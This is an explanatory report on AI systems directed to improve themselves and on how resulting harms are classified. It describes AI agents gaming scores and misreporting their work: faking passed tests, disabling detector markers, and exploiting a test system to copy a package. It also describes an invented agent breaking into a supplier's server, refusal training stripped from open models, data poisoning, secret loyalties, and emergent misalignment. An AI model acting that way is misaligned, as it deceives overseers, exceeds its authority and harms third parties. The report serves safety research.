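# Alignment failure or misuse? Classifying harm from AI systems directed to improve themselves

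## Self-directed improvement, misalignment and misuse

Self-directed improvement is a process in which an AI system, usually on human instruction, changes its own tools, memory, instructions or weights, or builds its successor. (Weights are the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds.) For example, a firm might tell an AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on a computer over many steps, to get better at some job without specifying how. If the improved system then does damage, people tend to explain it either as misuse, meaning that somebody used the system for a bad end, or as misalignment, meaning that the system came to pursue something that neither its maker nor its owner intended. Who is responsible and what needs fixing depend on which explanation is right. Self-directed improvement makes this hard to determine, because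 the system may go through many rounds of change between a person's instruction and the act that did the damage.

Recursive self-improvement, a better-known phrase, is the special case in which each improved version carries out the next round. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, described it as people asking a current AI to create a better one, its child, and then asking the child for a child of its own. Companies use the term loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the making of a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, sorts the meanings into five types, from productivity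 gains for human researchers up to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. He sees real progress only on the lowest two, in which AI helps staff with their work and strong models train smaller ones. But even an agent that has only edited its own instructions, far below the top of Naam's scale, can cause harm that needs explaining.

### Three levels of change

The shallowest kind of change alters only what surrounds the model, such as the programs it can call, the notes it keeps between sessions, and the standing instructions it reads before each task. For example, after failing to repair a bug, an agent saves a note that the payments module's tests need a running database, and writes a small script that starts one. A week later, with the same weights, it succeeds at the same repair. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes systems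 that adapt through tools, memory and feedback as "self-evolving agents", and distinguishes them from models that improve their internal capabilities. The practical difference is that a person can read the note and the script.

Changing the model's weights is a deeper form of self-improvement. The bug-fixing agent might write twenty candidate repairs for each of ten thousand old bugs, test them all, and pass the successful ones to a training program, which adjusts the model to produce more repairs like those. AI companies already use a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how this training process checks whether the model's text arrives at a verifiable answer and, if it does, makes similar text more likely. Nobody can read the resulting weights the way they can read a script.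 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues more generally that developers grow large models more than they design them, and that researchers who understand single mechanisms inside a model may still be unable to explain its behaviour as a whole. His essay is summarised in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026).

At the deepest level, the system helps to build a successor model by contributing code, data or experiments. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to help develop the next Claude. By Anthropic's own count, which Salvaggio cites, Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. The practice predates the alarm about it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The word "self"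 fits only loosely at this level, because the old model stays the same and the improvement is in its successors.

### The improvement loop

At every level, the work runs in a loop that starts with an objective. A person says what should improve, such as "fix bugs faster". A computer cannot measure progress against a phrase like that, so someone also has to pick a number, such as the share of old bugs that the agent repairs within an hour. This number is a proxy objective, a score that stands in for what people want but can go up without their getting it. People might even delegate setting the objective. Zittrain, in the Harvard Gazette, suggests that refining the definition of "better" could be one of the jobs that people give each new AI, and he notes how different the descendants might look after a few generations.

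Next, the system proposes a change, which is a new tool or a rewritten instruction for an agent's surroundings, or training data for the weights. Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to get training data: searching existing collections such as web archives, acting in an environment (for instance by running code) and learning from what happens, or writing new examples. The model then keeps the material that looks most useful for its own training. The step ends with a trial version, which may be an edited copy of the agent or a retrained model.

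The trial version then attempts a set of tasks, and an automatic evaluator compares its results with those of the version in service. The process depends heavily on this comparison. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." That claim is fairly good for bug repairs, where a test passes or fails, but much weaker for research. Salvaggio recounts an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished human-written papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they did not act on feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment was small and is weak evidence of what later agents will manage, but it fits the wider pattern that the biggest recent gains have come in coding and mathematics,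 where a machine can mark the answers.

Finally, a person or a program adopts or rejects the change. If the trial version scored higher, it usually replaces the old one, and the next round starts from there. A person may check all, some or none of the proposals. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement only if it runs without continuous human supervision and repeats, with each round using the output of earlier ones. Other programs, such as a separate grading model, may take part. Under that definition, a system might act after twenty rounds of changes that nobody has read, based on one sentence a person wrote at the start.

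### How far AI-led research has come

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is a grade on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, meaning that a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Claude did not reach the top grade, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how much of the work AI was doing, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range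 of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited AI with roughly 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

In OpenAI's newest figures, which run to October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development", and reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. In September, OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement),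 the Los Angeles Times reported. Although both companies assessed their own systems, neither company's figures show AI running the whole loop by itself.

### The people involved and four kinds of harm

Three parties matter when something goes wrong. The developer is the organisation that trained the original model. The operator, whom some writers call the "user", is the person or firm that directs the system in use. A third party is anyone else, such as a business whose server the system damages or a stranger who plants text on a web page for the agent to read. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, Anthropic is both developer and operator when it directs Claude to work on the next Claude.

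Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A fraudster who has an agent write and send thousands of phishing messages is misusing it, even though the agent may be following its instructions exactly. Some definitions also require that the use go against the developer's intent, which would exclude harm that the developer itself deliberately causes.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against what its developer or operator intends, and an alignment failure is harm that results from it. Kumari reports an example that OpenAI found while investigating its own agents. An agent assigned to recreate a software package discovered an unknown vulnerability in the testing system, used it to reach the original package, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. Nobody had told the agent to copy the package or attack the test.

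A mistake is harm that a system causes without knowing that its action would be harmful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the standard example of a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. It is awkward to say that a system "knows" something, and deciding what it knew in a given case takes evidence, but the difference between knowing and not knowing is real enough. The car's software misread the road, whereas the agent in OpenAI's test was not mistaken about where the original package was.

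Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that correcting one person or system would not have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the railways in 1914. On one prominent account of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring about a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If this account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

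This vocabulary started with two terms, misuse and accident. By 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article, dividing AI risks between the two had become a prevailing way to think about them. "Accident" meant harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, which covered both the car that misreads the road and the agent that cheats its test. The four-part vocabulary calls the first a mistake and the second misalignment, and Google DeepMind has since given all four terms exact definitions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both of the original terms focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

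They therefore added structure as a third perspective, and distinguished the three by whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the risk. Reducing misuse risk requires changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while reducing accident risk requires an engineer to be more patient, competent or cautious. Changing any one party's behaviour would barely reduce structural risk, so the useful interventions are those that change many parties' behaviour together, such as regulation and liability rules.

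One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's cases shows how a first diagnosis can mislead. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators initially blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that feature off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better vision software would not have removed those pressures or switched the emergency braking back on. Yet the case is less purely structural than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest, since a single engineer who insisted on leaving the feature on might have prevented the death. One event can fit two of the terms, and some researchers now question whether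 the labels are worth keeping.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a company that sells payroll software rents a capable model from an AI developer and sets it up as an agent for its security team. The head of the team gives it one instruction: "Make yourself better at finding flaws in our software." A program scores each version by the number of confirmed flaws it reports. In the early rounds, the agent rewrites its own instructions and builds a scanning tool. Later it gathers records of its successful searches, and a training service retrains the model's weights on them. Staff read the proposed changes for the first two rounds and approve the rest on the score alone. After the sixth round, the new version breaks into a server belonging to a supplier whose code the payroll software relies on, and copies files from it. The instruction does not mention other firms' systems.

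These facts are compatible with all four kinds of harm. The head of security may have wanted the supplier's files from the start and expected the agent to fetch them. Six rounds of scoring may have produced a system that breaks into whatever raises its count, against the wishes of everyone at the company. The new version may have mistaken the supplier's server for one of the company's own. Or the company may have stopped reading the changes because its competitors had, in which case another manager using another model could easily have had the same result. Such cases may also become harder to classify as systems improve. Kumari, summarising Pachocki's essay, warns that deliberate misuse could become harder to distinguish from behaviour that emerges on its own.

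The label matters first because it affects who is responsible for the break-in. According to an article in the National Law Review, a company that delegates work to an AI system remains responsible for what the system does. If that is right, the payroll company bears some responsibility whichever label applies, but the label affects who else does. The head of security would be personally responsible if she planned a theft, and perhaps the developer would be if the model already tended to ignore boundaries when it was supplied.

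The label also determines what people do to prevent the next break-in. Preventing another planned theft requires controls on who may direct the agent and for what purpose. A system that has learned to maximize its count needs a different score and a person to review its changes, while one that mistook the server's owner needs a reliable list of what the company owns. If competition drove the shortcuts, a rule that also binds competitors may do more than any repair inside one firm. A wrong label can leave the cause in place. If the scoring was at fault but the company decides it was theft, the company might dismiss the head of security and start round seven with the same score.

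## How people can steer self-improvement toward harm

In the simplest account of the payroll company's break-in, the head of security wanted the supplier's files and used the improvement loop to get them. Other people could have caused the same result. A criminal with no connection to the company could have downloaded an open model and retrained it to attack networks. An engineer at the developer could have built a secret preference for someone's interests into the model before the payroll company rented it. A stranger could have planted text that the agent later learned from. In each case a person intends the harm, but the cases differ in which step of the loop the person interferes with, and may differ in what the system is trying to do.

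### An operator with a harmful objective

Operators can most easily steer self-improvement toward harm because they already choose the objective. Suppose the head of security had written "make yourself better at getting into our supplier's servers" and scored each version of the agent by the files it brought back. Only she intends a theft. The agent is trying to do what she asked, and the later steps of the loop all work properly.

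She could also keep the innocent instruction and change only the score, so that a flaw in the supplier's software counts ten times as much as one in the company's own. A colleague who read the instruction would see nothing wrong, but the loop would optimize for the changed score. Developers train commercial models to refuse plainly criminal requests, which gives some protection against instructions that state a harmful aim openly. It gives less protection when a skill, such as finding software flaws, also has legitimate uses, because defenders ask for the same help every day.

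The head of security would only need to recognise a successful break-in, not know how to carry one out, because she could leave the method to the loop. The best evidence of how far a loop can get, given only a way to recognise success, comes from research with a benign goal.

### A loop that works on whatever it can score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that train bad behaviour out of other models. The researchers told the agents to fix ten failures, one at a time, in small open models. The failures included deception, leaking private information, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

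Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five public tests, whose questions the agents never saw. For each test, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not win by excelling at a single test. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

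The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the improvement carried over to a test that the researchers hid from the agents and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to devise their own methods, with up to eight hours each. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the 85% averages the winners of whole runs, one of which took more than 150 attempts, whereas the 20%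 averages single proposals. When Anthropic compares the best method from each group, the agents' is ahead by 20%. The human researchers also could not see their results and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They interpret it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that the researchers started from a human's idea. This result was less publicised but matters more for misuse, because once people had supplied the target, the tests and the rules, the agents did not need a method from them as well.

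Such a loop works the same way whether its target is good or harmful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already given similar agents a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and those agents also outperformed human researchers. If someone replaced a test of honesty with a test of successful lying, the loop would still keep whatever scored higher. Neither team ran that experiment, and a commercial model might refuse to take part in it, so the harmful version remains an inference, though only a small step from the existing results.

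A self-improvement loop optimizes for the score, which may not match the operator's goal. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance. A malicious operator would also have to guard against such cheating.

The study also included a trial closer to recursive self-improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours assembling training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Its best recipe, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%. Chen and colleagues measured only their ten failures and did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Even so, a small amount of data from one model substantially changed the behavior of a stronger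 successor, and data that encourages harmful behavior might have as large an effect.

### Retraining an openly released model

Someone who downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the weights, can change those weights directly, whereas an operator who rents a model works within limits set by the developer. The developer cannot take published weights back. The person retraining the model intends the harm and directs the system to raise its score on a harmful skill, usually after a first stage of training has removed its tendency to refuse. That person may control every step of the loop, but the change to the weights distinguishes this route from the others.

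Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far an attacker could train it toward harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers took the attacker's role and removed the model's refusals almost completely, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

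The researchers compared the retrained versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, scored lower on the rest, and roughly matched it on tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but the researchers had not retrained the others and so probably underrated them.

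The version retrained for hacking barely improved. It stayed below o3 on practice puzzles, and on simulated computer networks no model, o3 included, succeeded without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

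That conclusion applies only to one model and its competitors at the time. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, more than twenty times as many as gpt-oss. A week later, British and American government institutes published a joint assessment comparing its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes the remaining gap in hacking ability between open and closed models as "real but narrowing". Wallace and colleagues had foreseen that if each open release only has to be little more dangerous than the last, a series of them can reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to be the one that should have been stopped.

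Wallace and colleagues also left out self-improvement, which OpenAI's framework tracks as a third category of risk beside biology and hacking, because the model was nowhere near the framework's High threshold and extra training seemed unlikely to get it there. That was a fair judgement in August 2025, but OpenAI's agents now complete so much research unaided that a similar study of a current model could hardly omit it.

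### Hidden loyalties

An insider can also try to give a model a hidden loyalty, which lasts longer than one harmful skill. A hidden loyalty, which most researchers call a secret loyalty, is a disposition to serve one person or group over the model's legitimate overseers. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone caused the disposition on purpose and that nobody disclosed it. Some loyalties are activated only by a single trigger phrase, while at the other extreme the model continuously assesses whether its situation calls for acting on the loyalty. The resulting behaviour can range from one fixed action to any action the model predicts would help the person or group.

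*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known argument about the danger and was published by Forethought, a research organisation. It argues that seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work and answered to the plotter would remove that check. An openly loyal system would alarm everyone else, so a plotter inside an AI project has reason to make the loyalty secret. The report gives the example of a military robot that passes its security tests and helps carry out a coup after the army deploys it.

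Self-directed improvement strengthens the argument in two ways. When AI does most of the work of building a successor, fewer colleagues see what goes into it and can object. And a model already loyal to a particular person may shape the data and code for the next one, so one act of tampering could affect several generations. The insider intends the harm, perhaps together with the person the model is meant to serve. The successor tries to advance that person's interests while appearing to do ordinary work. The insider interferes mainly where the loop proposes training data or changes weights, and may also need to defeat the checks a successor must pass before it is adopted.

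*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a model can come to work against its overseers without anyone wanting that, but a hidden loyalty requires someone to interfere with the development process, for example by tampering with data, undermining an audit or editing weights. Investigators can therefore look for that interference, even if the finished model behaves just like one that went wrong by itself.

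The argument holds only if hidden loyalties escape detection, and its more alarming form also requires them to survive into successors. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside audits mostly missed narrow loyalties in small open models, while checks of the training data caught them. This is only partly reassuring, because an insider may control the training data or decide who else can look at it.

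The evidence that a loyalty would survive into a successor is indirect, since Lamerton and Roger did not test this. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) brings together two relevant earlier findings. In one, researchers trained a model to behave a certain way only when triggered, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training. In the other, a model passed on behavioural traits through data it had generated, although the content of the data did not express them. Together these findings make inheritance plausible, but they do not show that a complex loyalty would survive several rounds of real development, in which each successor also goes through a great deal of other training.

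*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports one suggestive case outside the laboratory, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The case shows that a model in public use can favour one person, but it does not by itself show that anybody intended this. Without intent, the case falls outside Forethought's definition.

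### Contamination from outside

A person with no access to the objective, the weights or the staff can still plant material for the system to read. Someone might publish a technical guide that falsely describes the supplier's server as a test machine belonging to the payroll company. The agent finds the guide, saves the claim as a note and later attacks the server. The person who published the guide intends the harm, while the agent is trying to carry out a legitimate assignment using information that looks useful. The interference occurs where the loop gathers data or experience.

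Self-improvement gives outsiders more ways to interfere because models increasingly choose their own training material. Yang and colleagues describe one system in which a model scores web documents for educational value and another that selects which pages to fetch. A filter that selects for educational value may let through a well-written falsehood. Contaminating training data also takes fewer documents than the size of the dataset suggests. Lamerton and Roger, reviewing earlier work, cite a finding that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden response to a trigger.

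But an outsider has much less control than an insider. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* points out that someone who plants text for a model's initial training sees little of what happens afterwards, and could probably instil only a basic response to a trigger. A loyalty that guides a model's judgement across many situations would be far harder to instil from outside.

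Someone can contaminate an agent's memory without changing its weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that hostile memories from one generation of an agent can persist as default assumptions in later ones, and that each reuse may reinforce them. In the payroll company's case, the agent might act on the false note in round two and record the result as a success, so that by round four several notes support the claim. A person could still find and delete the notes at that stage. Once the training service has retrained the weights on those records, deleting the notes would no longer be enough, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* says that the damage then becomes difficult to trace and repair. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that if a round of improvement changes the procedure for making later improvements,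 people have to reassess the safeguards on those later rounds too, because the earlier checks may no longer fit.

### What holds these routes back

Computing costs limit some attackers much more than others. Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure budget for the worst case. Chen and colleagues, working with small models, trained each version in half an hour and paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. They then ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would need far more hardware, so for now cost protects the strongest open models more than the small ones.

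The need for expertise is a weaker barrier to misuse than it was. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their biology data probably took more knowledge than a novice has. Agents that find their own training methods remove part of that requirement, but someone still has to build tests that measure the right thing. When Chen's agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

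Restricting access to weights is still the strongest barrier to retraining the best closed models or instilling a loyalty in them, since both generally require an insider or stolen weights. It does not stop an operator with a harmful objective, who needs only an account, or an outsider who plants text where the agent will read it.

The difficulty of scoring certain goals is the limit that self-improvement does least to remove. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, explains that when people cannot reliably judge safety research, optimisation favours the mistakes they are least likely to catch, and that many agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes. A criminal's self-improvement loop would have the same weakness. Solutions to hacking puzzles are easy to score, and Wallace and colleagues had 264 puzzles to train on, but none involved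 a previously unknown flaw in real software. A model's loyalty is even harder to score, because somebody planning a coup cannot run trial coups to test whether the model will act.

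## How self-improvement goes wrong without a harmful instruction

Suppose the head of security in the invented case meant exactly what she wrote, nobody tampered with the model, and no outsider planted false documents for the agent to read. The agent might still break into the supplier's server, because a round of improvement can change a system's behaviour in ways that nobody asked for. Researchers have documented four ways this happens. An agent may raise its score without doing the job. It may stop refusing dangerous requests as it gathers experience. Training on one kind of bad behaviour may bring out others. A model may also pass a trait to its successor through data that looks harmless to a reader.

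### Gaming the score

A proxy objective can fail even when the people who chose it are watching for trouble. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most real changes, so the Darwin version makes a change and measures the result.

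The system keeps an archive of working versions, which starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The resulting offspring then attempts the tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

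After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon levelled off in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the changes, so the improved versions were better at improving themselves. The gains also held when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the run. With the newer model, the original program solved 19% of a larger set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

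The tampering happened in a separate experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, adds that these false logs became part of the agent's own input, so it went on to treat untested code as tested.

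Zhang and colleagues told the system to fix this fault and scored each version from 0 to 2. A version earned one point if it invented no tool use on three programming tasks, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's program write special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model imitating the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a detector could find them. They told the agent not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from it.

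Over 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried ways to remove invented results from the output. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original program. The second change stopped the program from writing the markers. The model still invented results, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. The researchers discovered this by reading the archive's record of changes.

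Sakana AI calls the change "sabotaging" the detector, which may imply more planning than the evidence supports. The agent could not see how the detector worked, and its comment in the new code describes a switch from text markers to a structured format, a normal programming change. But Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more frequent when they left the detector's code visible, so in some runs the agent probably did exploit that code. A loop can produce cheating with or without a plan. If an agent makes many changes for ordinary reasons and one happens to stop the evaluator from detecting failures, that version gets the top score and the loop keeps it. Still, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone.

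The payroll company's score has a similar weakness. If the program that confirms flaws does not check whose software each flaw is in, a version that searches the supplier's server will report more flaws than one that stays within the company. Staff who approve changes on the score alone would see a good result for round six, but not that the system had searched the supplier's server.

Zhang and colleagues ran every version inside an isolated environment, limited its access to the web and kept a full record of its changes. They found no malicious behaviour. Their agent also could not alter the search process itself. In other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the agent can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

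### Safety behaviour that drifts

An agent can also become less safe without cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this drift by testing agents before and after they improved themselves. It covers four routes to self-improvement, in which the agent changes its model, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to complete a task).

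On the model route, the researchers examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, all became less safe after this training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model also became less safe after training on machine-generated planning tasks. Another system, which operates a computer and practises on tasks chosen to match its recent failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

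The self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that developers add safety behaviour late in training, as a thin layer that further training easily wears away. That would explain why harmless coding practice does damage.

To test the memory route, the researchers had SE-Agent, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair software for three rounds and record the strategies it learned. They then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without those notes. In a second experiment, they gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and observed how each handled a new case. To test the workflow route, they had a program called AFlow spend 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a Qwen2.5-72B agent used for coding tasks.

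| Route and system | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: SE-Agent | Refuses requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory: SE-Agent | Attack succeeds | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory: seven models given past cases | Takes an unsafe action (average) | 0% | 71.8% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Refuses requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Attack succeeds | 54.4% | 83.1% |

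The seven models went wrong by repeating whatever had earned good feedback in the records. In the medical example, reassurance and deep breathing had satisfied earlier patients, so the agent offered the same to a user who had been shot. GPT-5 was the least susceptible and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. The researchers wrote these records by hand for 40 test cases, so the 71.8% measures how easily a misleading history can sway a model. Agents in ordinary use may build up such histories less often.

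The AFlow result has a less obvious cause, since a person reading the improved workflow would have found no step that looked dangerous. The workflow generated three answers to each request and selected the best, which for an ordinary coding task is usually the most complete one. When the request was to write malware, selecting for completeness meant choosing a working attack over a harmless simulation of one.

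The tool route had two parts. In the first, each agent did a harmless task for which it might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive file, and then a similar task where careless reuse could do harm, such as unpacking a file rigged to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, and the paper's introduction gives only "over 76%". The agents wrote and reused insecure tools, but the experiment does not establish whether reuse made things worse, because it had no comparison group of agents that built a fresh tool each time.

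In the second part, the researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. Outsiders can exploit this weakness by deliberately planting malicious code, but the agent that adopts the code is making a mistake, because it has not noticed what the code does.

Simple repairs helped, but not enough. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero. A warning to check outside projects for danger had the largest effect, raising one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69%.

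A lower refusal rate causes harm only when somebody makes a harmful request or the agent encounters a trap, so this kind of drift often makes misuse easier. In the shot patient and customer-service cases, by contrast, no one asks for anything harmful. Either kind of failure could happen at the payroll company. By round six, the agent might have become less likely to refuse to enter systems without permission, or its notes might record that searching connected servers had always received good evaluations.

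### Narrow training that spreads

Training on one bad habit can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for ordinary code, supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. About 20% of the time, the trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of open questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions.

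Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain the change. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model learned from the original insecure examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms people who trust it, and applied that lesson elsewhere. In another version, they added a trigger phrase to the insecure examples. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary test without the phrase would have missed them.

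Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. The same month, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, corresponding to a "toxic persona", largely controls the effect. They also reversed the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples, which is encouraging, although developers have to know about the damage before they can repair it this way.

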